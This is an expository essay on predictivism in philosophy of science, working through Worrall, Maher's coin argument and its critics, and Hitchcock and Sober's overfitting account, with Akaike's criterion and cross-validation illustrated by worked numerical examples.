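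Once the wavelength is fixed, the theory can predict results that weren't needed to build it. For example, the first dark bands from a single slit 0.1 millimetres wide should appear 5.9 millimetres on either side of the centre. If they do, the result supports both the specific version and the core *unconditionally*. Similarly, suppose B7 also entails one of ten outcomes in a second experiment, while all ten are equally likely under A. If that outcome occurs, the odds against B7 fall from 10:1 to 1:1, so the probabilities of B7 and B both rise to 0.5.

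A fact can also support a theory unconditionally by following from the theory's core without any adjustment. Seen from the Earth, the planets sometimes seem to move backwards for a while. If the Earth and the other planets all orbit the sun, a planet should appear to do this whenever the Earth passes it. Ptolemy's astronomy could produce the effect only by adding circles and adjusting them to fit. On Worrall's account, the backward motion supports Copernicus's theory unconditionally, even though astronomers had known about it long before Copernicus.

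Worrall therefore has a good answer to Leplin's complaint about biography. He asks whether a theorist *needed* the fact to reach the theory, not whether she used it. The bright spot in the disk's shadow would have supported Fresnel's wave theory just as well if Fresnel had known about it all along, because it followed from the idea that light is a wave.

But the same experiment can support a theory's core with one part of its result and fix a parameter with another. The physicist uses the *spacing* of the fringes to calculate the wavelength, but she doesn't use the fact that there are fringes. That fact supports the core, because if light were a stream of particles that travelled in straight lines, there would be two bright patches and no fringes.

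### Evidence that everyone already knows

All these calculations use the probability the outcome had before anyone observed it. But once a result is known, its probability is arguably 1, as noted in the urn example, and A would then stay at 0.5. Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that Bayesians therefore can't explain how Einstein's theory gained support from the drift of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had established more than half a century before the theory. This is the *problem of old evidence*. If Glymour were right, only facts nobody knew yet could support a theory, so timing would matter enormously to a Bayesian.

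Howson's remedy, as with the urn, is to imagine not knowing the evidence. Strevens, who calls this replaying history, lists several objections to it. It breaks the usual Bayesian rule of starting from your current probabilities. If people have known something since before you were born, it is hard to say how probable you would find it if you didn't know it. The remedy also puts guesswork into a procedure that was supposed to be mechanical.

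Another proposal is that a theory's probability rises when someone discovers that it entails the old evidence. But as Strevens points out, someone who built a theory to entail a fact knows about the entailment as soon as the theory is finished. She has nothing left to discover, yet the fact should presumably give the theory some support.

Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, deny that there was ever a problem. After John has won a lottery, we can still say that he was unlikely to win if the lottery was fair. Likewise, we can ask how probable Mercury's drift would be if Newton's theory were true. They cite a calculation by Jefferys and Berger in which the drift favours Einstein's theory by about 30 to 1.

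This is sensible, but it amounts to Howson's remedy, and it works best where the odds are public, as in a lottery. The prior probabilities of theories are harder to judge. Someone who first hears of theory A after outcome 7 has to decide whether she would have given it a probability of 0.5 beforehand. If its author would have written a different theory for each of the ten outcomes, the author has in effect adjusted a parameter like B's, even though none appears in the theory.

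### Whether the theorist knew

Maher accepts the premise of the argument about Balmer's formula, that the probability of a hypothesis given E depends only on the hypothesis and E. But whether the theorist predicted E can be further evidence, as Herbert Simon pointed out in 1955. The calculation that put Penny's theory at 0.75 and Annie's at 0.5 used this further evidence. Paul Horwich objected that when someone sets out to find a theory that fits the data, all that matters is that the theory does fit. Maher answered that this merely restates the view Horwich was trying to defend.

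The reply shows that timing could matter, and Mortera and Thompson describe a case in which it plainly does, based on a real murder in California. Police saw a man running from a park where someone had just stabbed a drug dealer to death, and he had the victim's blood on his clothes. A local resident had seen nobody else nearby, and the man refused to answer questions. Mortera and Thompson start from even odds, estimate how probable each of these facts would be if he were guilty or innocent, and reach a 97% probability of guilt.

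The defendant then says that he only witnessed the murder, and that the killer was "a huge Samoan guy". Samoans and other Pacific Islanders make up about 1% of the city's population. A DNA consultant also reports that blood from an unknown person at the scene has a profile about 300 times more probable if that person is Samoan. The probability of guilt drops to 36% if the defendant didn't know about the DNA report when he told his story, but is over 90% if he did.

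Almost all of this gap comes from one comparison. An innocent man who saw a Samoan commit the murder would say so in either case. A guilty man who hadn't heard about the DNA would have only a 5% chance of inventing a Samoan, by Mortera and Thompson's estimate, so the story has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of the Samoan theory. A guilty man who had heard about it would be certain to tell this story, so the ratio falls to 1. (The 5% is a guess, and it matters. They considered 1%, which would have brought the 36% down to about 10%.)

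Order makes no difference to the rest of the evidence. The time at which the defendant thought of his defence does not change how probable the blood on his clothes is if he is guilty, or how probable it is if he is innocent. Mortera and Thompson conclude that there is no general rule about whether new evidence is better than old. New evidence is sometimes worse. A forensic analyst who knows whom an eyewitness picked out may be more inclined to find a match, so her report is worth less than if she had not known.

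The comparison with science is imperfect in one respect. If the defendant is innocent, the obvious explanation for his accurate description of the killer is that he saw him, but a scientist who correctly predicts a measurement hasn't seen it. For her success to count in the same way, something else must have been able to lead her to the right answer. Maher suggests a reliable method of producing hypotheses.

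## Success as evidence of a reliable method

Maher explains the idea with a coin. Somebody tosses a seemingly normal coin 99 times and records a jumble of heads and tails. A subject who can see the record has to state the results of the first 100 tosses. She reads out the 99 results and predicts heads for the 100th. She can't be wrong about the first 99, so the probability that her whole list is right is the probability that the 100th toss lands heads. The people Maher asked put this at about 1/2.

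A different subject writes down predictions for 100 coin tosses before anyone tosses the coin. Her list also looks random. The first 99 tosses all match her list. She predicted heads for the 100th toss, and the people Maher asked were nearly certain that she would be right.

The accommodator and the predictor have given the same list, and the same 99 results agree with it, so our greater trust in the predictor has to come from how each of them arrived at the list. The accommodator is probably guessing the last toss. The predictor could have guessed all 99, but it is far more likely that she has some way of telling how the coin will land. Perhaps it is a trick coin and she knows the trick. We can trust her about the last toss without knowing what her method is.

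### How quickly success builds trust

Suppose a subject is predicting coin tosses, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that she has a method that never fails. Otherwise, she is guessing. A guesser gets each toss right half the time, so each correct prediction doubles the odds that she has the method. The chance that her next prediction is right is the probability that she has the method plus half the probability that she is guessing.

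| Tosses so far | Probability that she has the method, if she predicted them all | Chance that her next call is right, if she predicted them all | Chance that her next call is right, if she had the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.5005 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.9991 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |

After ten correct calls in a row, luck is still a much better explanation than a reliable method with a prior probability of one in a million, even though a guesser manages ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. The probability that the next call will be correct rises mostly between the 15th toss, when it is still 0.52, and the 25th, when it is 0.99. After 99 correct calls the prior hardly matters, because each correct call doubles the odds in favor of a reliable method, and 99 doublings multiply them by about 6 × 10²⁹.

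The last column never changes because a guesser can read out a record as accurately as someone who has the method. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the accommodator's 99 correct results leave the probability that she has the method at one in a million.

### Maher's theorem

Maher's general argument uses five symbols:

- **H** is the hypothesis, such as the list of 100 results.
- **E** is the evidence, which H entails, such as the first 99 results.
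- **M** is the method that produced the hypothesis. M_H is the statement that M produced H.
- **O** is the statement that M had the truth about E available to it when it produced H.
- **R** is the statement that M is reliable.

By the reliability of a method, Maher means the objective probability that a hypothesis is true, given that the method produced it. This is a fact about the method, and the people judging the hypothesis may not know it. In his 1988 proof he allows only two possibilities. Either M is perfect, so that everything it produces is true, or it is no better than picking hypotheses at random. With H for the theory and M_H added, the predictivist inequality becomes

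**P(H | M_H, E and not-O) > P(H | M_H, E and O)**

The proof runs as follows.

1. Compare how probable it is that a perfect method and a random one would each produce a hypothesis that fits E. If the method had E available, both are certain to. If it did not, a perfect method that takes a stand on E must get it right, while a random one will sometimes get it wrong. With 20 tosses, the random method has about one chance in a million.
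2. H also makes claims that go beyond E, such as heads on the next toss. These claims might be more typical of a perfect method than of a random one, or the reverse. Maher assumes that any such difference is the same whether or not the method had E, so it cannot cancel the predictor's advantage.
3. He also assumes that R is equally probable in both cases before we hear what the method produced. By Bayes' theorem, R is then more probable after a successful prediction than after an accommodation.
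4. Let p be the probability that the method is perfect, and let d be the probability that H is true if the method is random and H fits E. The probability of H is then p + d(1 − p). As long as d is less than 1, a higher p gives H a higher probability.

The advantage of prediction over accommodation is therefore (1 − d) multiplied by the difference between the two values of p. With 20 tosses this is 0.5 × 0.51, or about 0.26, which is the gap between 0.76 and 0.5 in the table. Prediction adds little if d is close to 1, because H would then be probable even if it came from a random method. It also adds little if the evaluator already had a firm opinion of the method, since p would hardly change.

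Maher thought his result overturned a view common among philosophers of science, including Popper, that how someone discovered a hypothesis doesn't affect how well supported it is. If some methods yield true hypotheses more often than others, evidence that a hypothesis came from a more reliable method supports that hypothesis.

### Where the theorem fails

Maher counts it as a merit of his account that it identifies conditions under which predictivism is false. He thought earlier predictivists had overlooked these conditions. Two of his assumptions together require that learning whether the method had the evidence does not by itself provide information about the hypothesis or the method.

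Maher describes an experimenter who tosses a coin 100 times in private. If the last toss was heads, he shows the subject the first 99 results and asks her to call the 100th. If it was tails, he shows her nothing and asks her to call all 100. Anyone who knows this arrangement can work out that an accommodator, who has seen the 99 results, is right if she calls heads on the last toss, while a predictor, who has seen none, is wrong if she does, even if all her other calls were correct.

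Suppose that competent people insist on seeing the record of tosses before they commit themselves, and that nearly everyone willing to predict without it is a crank. Half of the people who ask for the record have a perfect method, compared with one in a million of those who don't. An accommodator then has a 0.75 chance of calling the next toss correctly. A predictor who has called 10 tosses correctly still has only a 0.5005 chance, and she needs 20 correct calls to match the accommodator. Maher considers this sort of case abnormal in science, which seems optimistic because careful people in many fields do wait for data.

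The remaining assumptions are less troublesome:

- Nobody is certain beforehand whether the method is reliable. If we knew that the predictor was guessing, 99 lucky guesses would leave her with a 1/2 chance on the next toss. If we knew that the accommodator had a perfect method, we would believe her about the next toss too.
- H is not already certain given E. An accommodator who reads out 99 results and stops there has made no claim that could still be wrong, and no predictor can improve on that. Mayo's "theory" about the average score of a class is of this kind.
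- A reliable method is at least as likely as a random one to take a stand on E. Suppose that people with a perfect method agree to call unseen tosses only 1% of the time, while guessers always agree. Agreeing is then evidence of guessing, and it takes seven correct calls to make up for it. Maher's defence is that a scientist who makes a bold prediction is usually confident, and that confidence is some sign of competence, or at least no sign of incompetence. (Cranks are confident too, of course.)
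- The rest of H is no more revealing about the method in one case than in the other. Imagine that guessers nearly always recite the same memorized sequence, which starts with tails and has heads in 100th place. A guesser who has seen 99 tosses would begin the sequence and say tails, so an accommodator who says heads is probably not guessing. A predictor who recites the whole sequence would say heads anyway. If the coin happens to follow the sequence, her success is hardly evidence of a method at all.
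- A random method has some chance of hitting on E. This mostly keeps the proof from dividing by zero. If guessers could never have produced E, a predictor who did produce it would be all the more impressive.

Maher also assumes, for simplicity, that a method with access to E always produces a hypothesis that fits E. Real scientists sometimes have good reason to distrust a measurement and keep a theory that conflicts with it.

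### Methods that are sometimes right

No scientist's method is perfect, but most are better than chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maher showed in 1990 that predictivism still follows if methods can have any degree of reliability.

Suppose 90% of subjects call tosses correctly half the time, 9% are right 70% of the time, and 1% are right 90% of the time. Someone chosen at random has a 0.52 chance of being right about the next toss. If she calls 10 tosses correctly in a row, this rises to 0.78. If she gets 8 out of 10, it rises only to 0.58, because ordinary guessers sometimes get 8 out of 10 and there are many more of them. If she had already seen the record of the 10 tosses, the chance stays at 0.52.

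A single correct scientific prediction can also greatly raise the probability that a method is good. Suppose one method in five is good, that good methods yield a true theory half the time and bad ones 1% of the time, and that a false theory has a 10% chance of predicting the result of a certain experiment correctly. A good method then leads to a correct prediction 55% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), and a bad one about 11% of the time (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1). When a theorist predicts the result correctly, the probability that her method is good rises from 0.2 to 0.56. If she already knew the result and discarded theories that didn't fit it, the probability stays at 0.2.

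In this example, among theories that give the right result, 91% of those from good methods are true, compared with 9% of those from bad methods. A scientist's theory therefore has a probability of about 0.55 of being true if she predicted the result and 0.26 if she accommodated it. Having the result helped the accommodator, whose theory would otherwise have had a probability of only 0.11.

### Whether science is like tossing coins

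Howson and Franklin, in *Maher, Mendeleev and Bayesianism* (1991), agreed with Maher about his coin example and gave a shorter proof. They treated the accommodator as a device that takes in 99 results and repeats them with a prediction of the 100th added. The device would do this whatever the 99 results were, so they are no evidence of whether it is reliable. But they denied that the argument applies to science.

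Maher's scientific example was Dmitri Mendeleev, who used his periodic table to predict undiscovered chemical elements. Howson and Franklin took Mendeleev's "method" to be his theory that the table is correct. On this reading, the theory entails that the elements exist regardless of what Mendeleev knew when he drew up the table, so the evidence supports it equally whether he predicted the elements or accommodated them. Howson and Franklin thought the discoveries had impressed chemists because no other plausible theory explained them.

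This objection fails because it treats the method as the theory. By "method", Maher meant Mendeleev's practice of looking for patterns in the properties of the elements, which other chemists distrusted. This practice can produce a false table. If Mendeleev had already known about the extra elements, he would have made room for them whether or not the practice was reliable, so only by predicting them could he provide evidence that it was.

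Howson and Franklin also imagined a Mendeleev who publishes his table after chemists find the elements, then reveals that he had thought of it beforehand. They considered it absurd that this biographical detail should make any difference to the evidence. It seems less absurd if he can prove that he thought of the table first. His word alone would be weak evidence, since anyone can make such a claim afterwards. But if he produced a sealed letter describing the elements, dated years before anyone found them, other chemists would surely take his next prediction more seriously.

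In their support, they quoted Yuval Ne'eman, a physicist who helped originate the eightfold way, a scheme for classifying particles. Ne'eman said that the importance people attach to a successful prediction is a matter of "human psychology rather than scientific methodology". He thought the scheme would have been just as good if physicists had already found the particle it predicted. Hudson (2006), in *Howson on Novel Prediction*, replied that a predictivist can agree, as long as Ne'eman would have made no use of the particle in devising the scheme. Maher's O fits this reply because it concerns what the method had to work with, not the date of a discovery.

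Hudson then argued that Howson and Franklin's own formula supports predictivism whenever the subject was unlikely to have advance knowledge. Howson found a mistake in Hudson's algebra. Hudson had claimed that the accommodator's 99 results are far more probable if she has advance knowledge than if she doesn't, and also that these results leave the probability of her having it unchanged. The two claims can't both be true, so Howson is right. The mistake does not affect the answer for the coin, on which everyone agrees.

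Hudson's treatment of Mendeleev has a more serious problem. A critic had accused him of confusing credit for the scientist with support for the hypothesis. He replied that credit is irrelevant because a successful prediction confirms a set of claims about the subject matter, in this case the theory of the periodic table. But this reply accepts Howson and Franklin's view of what the method is, and their conclusion then follows. Hudson's better reply was that credit does sometimes affect support, since we give more weight to evidence from an honest person than to the same evidence from a liar.

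Maher rejected Howson and Franklin's criticisms in 1993, though he allowed that Bayesians who see no special value in prediction may be partly right. In their favour, a chemist who can judge the periodic table on its chemical merits has less need of Mendeleev's predictive record. In the formula, the better the independent reasons for H, the closer d is to 1 and the less a successful prediction can add.

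In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), Worrall objects instead that Maher identifies no scientifically important way in which the order of theory and evidence matters, and that Maher's account is a less well-formulated version of Worrall's own. He is right that order doesn't matter if order means dates. But Worrall's account distinguishes facts that follow from the core of a theory from facts that merely fix one of its parameters, and the coin predictor hasn't told us any theory that could have a core. We still trust her, so Maher seems to have found something that Worrall's account leaves out.

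### Lucky winners

Howson also objected that a successful predictor may just be lucky. He imagined so many computers, each printing a different sequence of heads and tails, that one is certain to match the 99 tosses. If we are sure that none of them can reliably predict coin tosses, the match gives us no reason to trust the matching computer about the next toss. Douglas and Magnus report that Barnes makes a similar point about people. In a large enough community of coin predictors, the successful one looks like a lottery winner.

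Neither case contradicts the theorem. Howson's computers have no chance of being reliable, whereas Maher assumes that the method has some chance. In Barnes's case, whether the size of the crowd matters depends on where the prior comes from. If a million people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of having a perfect method, we should expect about one expert and about one lucky guesser to call 20 tosses correctly, so a winner has about an even chance of being an expert, as in the table.

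Suppose instead that there is only a one-in-a-million chance that *anyone* in the crowd has such a method, and that at most one person has it. Each member then starts with a one-in-a-million-million chance of having it. After 20 correct calls, the winner's chance is still only about one in a million. Our doubts about coin predictors are mostly of this second kind, because we doubt that anyone can predict coin tosses. Barnes is therefore right that our trust in the winner should drop.

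Douglas and Magnus cite Bode's law, a numerical rule for the sizes of the planets' orbits, as a scientific example of success without any known reason behind it. The rule fitted Uranus and the asteroid belt, but nobody could explain why it should hold, and Neptune was later found far from where the rule put it. In Maher's terms, astronomers had little reason to give the rule a high prior probability, and two successes were too few to make up for this.

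### Lange's alternating sequence

In 2001 Marc Lange changed one detail of Maher's example, making the first 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. As before, one subject has the record and the other has correctly predicted every toss, and both say that the alternation will continue. Most of us would now trust them about equally. Lange concluded that Maher's original example doesn't show a difference between prediction and accommodation as such.

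His explanation uses Nelson Goodman's term *arbitrary conjunction* for a statement whose parts are unrelated, so that evidence for one part is no evidence for the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example joins the composition of the sun, the day of the week on a certain date and the fact that 17 is a prime number. A jumbled list of tosses looks like an arbitrary conjunction, so getting the first 99 right seems to have no bearing on the 100th. When the predictor gets them all right, we conclude that something we hadn't noticed connects them. With the alternating tosses, we can already see a connection.

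Using the figures in the table again, suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that some mechanism makes the coin alternate. Each alternating toss doubles the odds on this mechanism, so after 20 tosses the next has a 0.76 chance of continuing the pattern. The accommodator now has this advantage too, because the evidence is about the coin and not about her. The predictor gains hardly anything extra, since a guesser might easily choose an alternating sequence.

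Lange's example doesn't refute Maher's argument. After 99 alternating tosses, the next call is very probably right even if the predictor is guessing, so d is close to 1 and the formula gives prediction almost no advantage. Lange has identified the conditions under which the effect is too small to notice, but it is still large in Maher's original example.

Lange thinks that scientists who accommodate evidence tend to produce arbitrary conjunctions, and that this explains much of their bad reputation. When Lorentz added the contraction of moving bodies to his theory of electricity, for instance, evidence for the contraction did not support the rest of the theory, or the other way round. In Lange's view, this is essentially why Einstein rejected the contraction as ad hoc. If Lange is right, prediction is a sign that the parts of a theory belong together, which makes his view a form of weak predictivism.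 (Worrall thinks that Lange's account fails too.)

### White's archer

That a theory entails certain data is a matter of logic, like the fact that 7 is greater than 5, and nothing *causes* it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, one popular argument for predictivism is therefore mistaken in claiming that only a theory's truth could explain why it fits data that nobody built it to fit. The theorist's choice of a theory that entails the data does need explaining, since she could have chosen so many others.

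Roger White defended predictivism in 2003 by arguing that successful prediction is evidence of a reliable method. He considered two explanations of why a theorist chose a theory that entails the data. She may have designed it to do so, or her way of arriving at it may have given her a good chance of reaching the truth. Her success is evidence for the second explanation if we know that she did not design the theory to fit, but not if we know that she did, because the design already explains the fit.

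White compares the theorist to an archer whose aim may be good or bad. We can extend the comparison by supposing that she is shooting in the dark. We can't see the bullseye, which stands for the truth, but we hear a thud whenever an arrow hits the board around it. A thud is some evidence that she has good aim, and therefore that the arrow may be near the bullseye. But if the arrow ran along a wire fixed to the board, we would hear a thud however badly she aimed.

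White's argument is close to Maher's without the algebra, but White calls his view *strong* predictivism. He means that prediction would keep some of its advantage even for an observer who had all the scientific community's evidence and background knowledge. Such an observer still could not be sure how reliable the community's methods are, because they depend on our senses, measuring instruments and principles for weighing evidence, none of which can be fully inspected. A successful prediction would therefore still be evidence that the methods work.

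Dellsén nevertheless counts White as a weak predictivist, along with Maher and Lange. This is the better label if strong predictivism means that prediction is better *in itself*, because White values prediction as a sign of reliability. He disagrees with other weak predictivists about whether anyone could ever know for certain how good a theorist's method is.

Whether we need successful predictions to judge a method's reliability depends on the kind of method. If Annie's method is an explicit procedure, such as drawing the straight line that best fits the points, she can apply it to the first 10 of her 20 measurements and see whether it leads to the same theory. Other people can check this, so they don't need to know which measurements she had seen. If she relied on a hunch, she can't forget the data and have the hunch again. Her record of predictions may then be the best evidence of how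 good her hunches are, but only for the kind of question it covers. The same limit applies when an AI system writes a theory of alignment.

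## Success as evidence against overfitting

In his argument, Maher doesn't specify what an unreliable method does wrong. Hitchcock and Sober base their defence of predictivism on one mistake such a method can make, *overfitting*, which means fitting the noise in the data as well as the pattern, which makes the fitted model less accurate on new data.

Suppose each weight we hang on a spring stretches it by 2 centimetres, but each reading is 1 centimetre too high or too low. With one to five weights, we read 3, 3, 7, 7 and 11 centimetres. The straight line that best fits these readings misses each of them by about a centimetre, while a curve (a polynomial of degree four) passes exactly through all five. For six weights, the line predicts a stretch of 12.2 centimetres, close to the true 12, but the curve predicts 43.

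As Douglas and Magnus point out, one can almost always find a polynomial that passes through every data point, but nobody draws it, because we know that the data contain errors. The same problem comes up in astronomy. Forster (2006), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success*, considers models like those of Copernicus, in which planets move on circles carried around on other circles. Adding a circle can never make the model's best fit worse, since the new circle could have a radius of zero. With enough circles, the model can come as close as we like to any path. Kepler's ellipses fit the planets only approximately, so some Copernican model fits the observed positions better than Kepler's laws do. If a close fit were all that mattered, astronomers should have preferred that model to Kepler's laws.

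### Akaike's criterion

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published a way to correct for this. In his sense, a *model* is a family of curves with some adjustable parameters. All straight lines, for example, make up a model with two parameters, the slope and the height. Akaike's criterion gives each model a score:

**score = log-likelihood of the model's best-fitting curve − number of adjustable parameters**

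The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of how probable the data are if the curve is right. A higher number means a closer fit.

Suppose that a model with two parameters has a log-likelihood of −50, and a model with six parameters has one of −48.5. The second model fits better, since its best curve makes the data about 4.5 times as probable. But the first model scores −52 and the second −54.5, so we should expect the first to predict new data better. The four extra parameters needed to raise the log-likelihood by more than 4 to be worth having, and they raised it by only 1.5. (Many textbooks multiply everything by −2, as University of Southampton's *AIC and model reduction* does. The scores are then 104 and 109, and the lower one wins.)

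Hitchcock and Sober's example of Marsha, who measures the width of her desk, helps show why each parameter lowers the score by one point. Suppose she measures it ten times, with errors whose squares average 1, and uses the mean of her readings as her estimate.

1. The squared distances of the ten readings from the true width add up to 10 on average.
2. Their squared distances from their own mean add up to only 9 on average, because the mean is the number that makes this sum as small as possible.
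3. If she takes ten new readings, their squared distances from the old mean add up to 11 on average, because the old mean is slightly off.
4. If the errors follow a bell curve, the log-likelihood is a constant minus half the sum of squares. Marsha's estimate therefore looks better on the old readings than on new ones by half of 11 − 9, which is 1.

Hitchcock and Sober use the example of Marsha to show that accommodation is often harmless. She measures a desk once, reads 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She has only one parameter to fit, so she runs little risk of overfitting. In larger models, each adjustable parameter makes the fit look better than it is by roughly the same amount, and Akaike's criterion subtracts that amount for every parameter.

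The score estimates how accurately a model will predict new data of the same kind, not how likely the model is to be true. Forster explains that the estimate is right on average over many samples but can be wrong for any one of them. It also depends on conditions that may not hold. Akaike's theorem doesn't apply, for example, to a model with as many parameters as data points, such as the bendy curve for the spring. In *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, Dowe, Gardner and Oppy argue that Akaike's criterion is inadequate for many statistical problems, and defend a Bayesian measure of simplicity instead.

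### Penny and Annie's theories

In the full version of the story, Penny and Annie may arrive at different theories, and Hitchcock and Sober ask whether Penny's is likely to be more accurate in future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think the answer depends on what the evaluator knows.

If Penny and Annie propose the same theory, Penny has no advantage, because any reason to trust her theory is also a reason to trust Annie's. An evaluator who has both the curve and the data can see for herself whether the curve follows the noise. Maher's coin example doesn't contradict this, although the predictor and the accommodator there give the same list. We imagine each of them alone, and nobody can tell from an irregular list of heads and tails whether it will be right about the next toss.

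If Penny and Annie propose different theories and the evaluator can work out both scores, Penny's success still adds no evidence beyond those scores. Suppose Penny proposes a straight line, which scores −52 on all 20 measurements, and Annie proposes a curve with six parameters, which scores −54.5. The evaluator should expect the straight line to predict better, whoever proposed it. The scores already include the 10 measurements that Penny predicted, so giving her extra credit for them would count them twice.

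Douglas and Magnus disagree with this verdict, partly because calculating a score can't show that the conditions for using it hold. They also point to what Malcolm Forster and Sober called the *subfamily problem* in 1994. Suppose Annie fits her six-parameter curve to the data and then declares that five of the values are part of her theory. Only one parameter is now adjustable. The log-likelihood is still −48.5, so her score rises to −49.5 and she beats Penny with the same curve as before.

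According to *Simplicity and the sub-family problem for model selection*, balancing fit against simplicity gives good results only when we have some reason, independent of the data, to consider each of the models. This seems right, and Annie has no such reason for her five numbers. But it means that an evaluator can't count the parameters until she knows where the numbers came from, and the scores were supposed to make that kind of biographical information unnecessary. A successful prediction helps here, because if Penny had taken five numbers from the noise in her first 10 measurements and called them part of the theory, she would probably have failed to predict the other 10, however she counted her parameters.

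Prediction matters most when the evaluator doesn't know what the theories are, or doesn't know how Penny and Annie arrived at them. She then can't check for overfitting directly, but Penny's success is some evidence that her theory would have the higher score. Hitchcock and Sober's predictivism is therefore local. It is also weak, because they value a successful prediction only as a sign that the theorist has not overfitted. They suggest that accommodation is bad practice only if the theorist's methods don't guard against overfitting.

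They take no position on how common each case is in science, but the last case must be very common outside curve-fitting. Douglas and Magnus note that a theory can be too closely tailored to known facts, much as a curve can, and there is no formula for detecting this. Hitchcock and Sober suggest treating a theory's claims about what exists as something like adjustable parameters. The analogy is helpful, but nobody can count such claims the way one counts a polynomial's coefficients.

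### Two inequalities

When the evaluator can't see the theories, she has to reason from their success to how the theorists built them. Either a theorist *balanced* fit against simplicity or she overfitted. One way to write the argument uses two inequalities:

1. **P(Penny's theory predicts the new data | she balanced) > P(Penny's theory predicts the new data | she overfitted)**
2. **P(Annie's theory fits her data | she balanced) ≤ P(Annie's theory fits her data | she overfitted)**

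The first inequality implies that Penny's success is evidence that she balanced, but the second implies that Annie's good fit is not evidence that she did, because overfitting readily produces a good fit.

Suppose that half of all scientists overfit, and that theories from scientists who balance predict the next batch of data well 80% of the time, compared with 20% for overfitted theories. Penny's success raises the probability that she balanced from 0.5 to 0.8. Her theory then has a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 chance of predicting another batch well. If Annie's theory was certain to fit her data whether or not she overfitted, the probability that she balanced stays at 0.5, and her theory has a 0.5 chance of predicting the next batch well.

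Lee (2011), in *Hitchcock and Sober on Weak Predictivism*, also describes the core of the argument as two likelihood inequalities, and argues that there is no good reason to believe the second. If the second is the claim about Annie's fit, one reason to doubt it is that a scientist who overfits may be careless in other ways and end up with a theory that doesn't even fit the data she has.

But the argument still works without the second inequality as written above, as long as Annie's fit is weaker evidence of balancing than Penny's success. Suppose that 95% of the accommodators who balance achieve a good fit, compared with 90% of those who overfit. The second inequality is then false, but Annie's fit raises the probability that she balanced only from 0.5 to 0.51, which is still far below the probability that Penny did.

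The first inequality matters more, because if it is false, Penny's success isn't evidence of anything useful. It would be false if the measurements had almost no noise, or if the new data were so similar to the old that an overfitted curve would predict them equally well. Otherwise it seems safe, since poor accuracy on new data is part of what overfitting means.

Lee also finds that the argument can, surprisingly, favor accommodation. Annie built her theory on 20 measurements and Penny built hers on 10, so if both of them balanced, Annie's theory should be better. Suppose that 90% of scientists balance, and that a balanced theory built on 20 measurements predicts the next batch well 90% of the time, while the other figures stay the same. After her success, Penny almost certainly balanced (0.97), and her theory has a 0.78 chance of predicting the next batch well, compared with 0.83 for Annie's.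 Unless the evaluator thinks that overfitting is fairly common, she should therefore prefer Annie's theory.

(Penny can make up the difference. Once her prediction has succeeded, she can use all 20 measurements to adjust the parameters of her theory.)

### Held-out data and cross-validation

If Annie applies her procedure to only 10 of her 20 measurements, she can also see how well the resulting curve predicts the other 10. This is standard practice in machine learning. In notes for a course at the University of Edinburgh, Murray and Onken (2019) fit polynomials of various degrees to some points and check them against points they held out. The curve of degree two is too simple to capture the pattern, and the curve of degree nine shows clear signs of overfitting. The held-out points are use-novel even though they are no newer than the others.

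Holding out half of the data is wasteful when there are only a few measurements. *Cross-validation* avoids this by holding out different parts of the data in turn. In the version Forster discusses, one leaves out a single data point, fits the model to the others, and records the squared error in predicting the missing point. One then repeats this for every other point and averages the squared errors.

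The table does this for the spring. The cubic curve has four parameters, one fewer than the curve that passes through all five readings.

| Model | Adjustable parameters | Average squared error on readings used for fitting | Average squared error on readings left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.96 | 2.98 |
| Cubic curve | 4 | 0.73 | 110 |
| Degree-four curve | 5 | 0 | Undefined |

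The cubic fits the five readings slightly better than the straight line does, but it is very bad at predicting readings it wasn't fitted to. For example, if we leave out the first reading, the cubic through the other four predicts that one weight will shorten the spring by 13 centimetres. The degree-four curve can't be tested this way, because infinitely many such curves pass through any four readings. Forster concludes that a model like this has no empirical success, despite its perfect fit.

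Forster also proves that when we fit curves by least squares, as here, the error on a point is never smaller when we leave it out than when we use it for fitting. The difference between the two errors shows how much of the fit comes from adjustment. Mervyn Stone showed in 1977 that cross-validation and Akaike's criterion give approximately the same result when the conditions of Akaike's theorem hold. But cross-validation doesn't require those conditions or a count of parameters.

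Testing a model on an observation left out of the fitting can still miss something important. With enough observations of the planets, leaving one out makes almost no difference to the best curve, and a Copernican model with very many circles may predict the missing observation better than Kepler's ellipses. Forster points out that this test makes no use of Kepler's third law, which says that the cube of a planet's average distance from the sun, divided by the square of its period, is the same for every planet. He proposes leaving out a whole planet instead. If we measure periods in years and distances in multiples of the Earth's distance, the ratio for the Earth is 1. Jupiter takes 11.86 years to orbit the sun, so its distance should be the cube root of 11.86², or 5.20, which is correct. A model that gives each planet its own set of circles can't make this prediction. Forster connects this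 kind of success with Whewell's consilience.

Cross-validation makes it harder to maintain a simple rule against using the same data twice, because every data point is used both to adjust the model and to test it, though never in the same round. Steele and Werndl's *Model-Selection Theory* uses a case from climate science to argue that it is too crude to say that data used to adjust a model can never also help confirm its predictions. A second article by Steele and Werndl, *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, finds that some standard statistical tests let scientists confirm a model with the data they used to adjust it, but that cross-validation preserves part of the usual preference for use-novel data.

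### Using a test too often

Held-out data are useful only while they stay unused, and it is easy to use them by accident. Suppose 1,000 people guess the answers to the same 100 true-or-false questions. The best of them will probably get about 66 right. If we give the winner 100 new questions, we should expect her to get 50 right.

A developer who tries 1,000 versions of a model on the same test and keeps the best one is in a similar position. Even if she never fitted a parameter to the test answers, her choice of version is in effect a parameter with 1,000 settings, and she has used the test to set it, just as Howson's theorist used outcome 7 to fix the setting of theory B. The test data have become fitted data, so the winning score overstates how well the model will do on other data. *Learning and overfitting* (UMass Amherst lecture slides, 2014) lists "amazing facts" that include mutual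 funds that beat the market and hidden prophecies in texts, both of which are easy to find if one searches enough funds or enough text.

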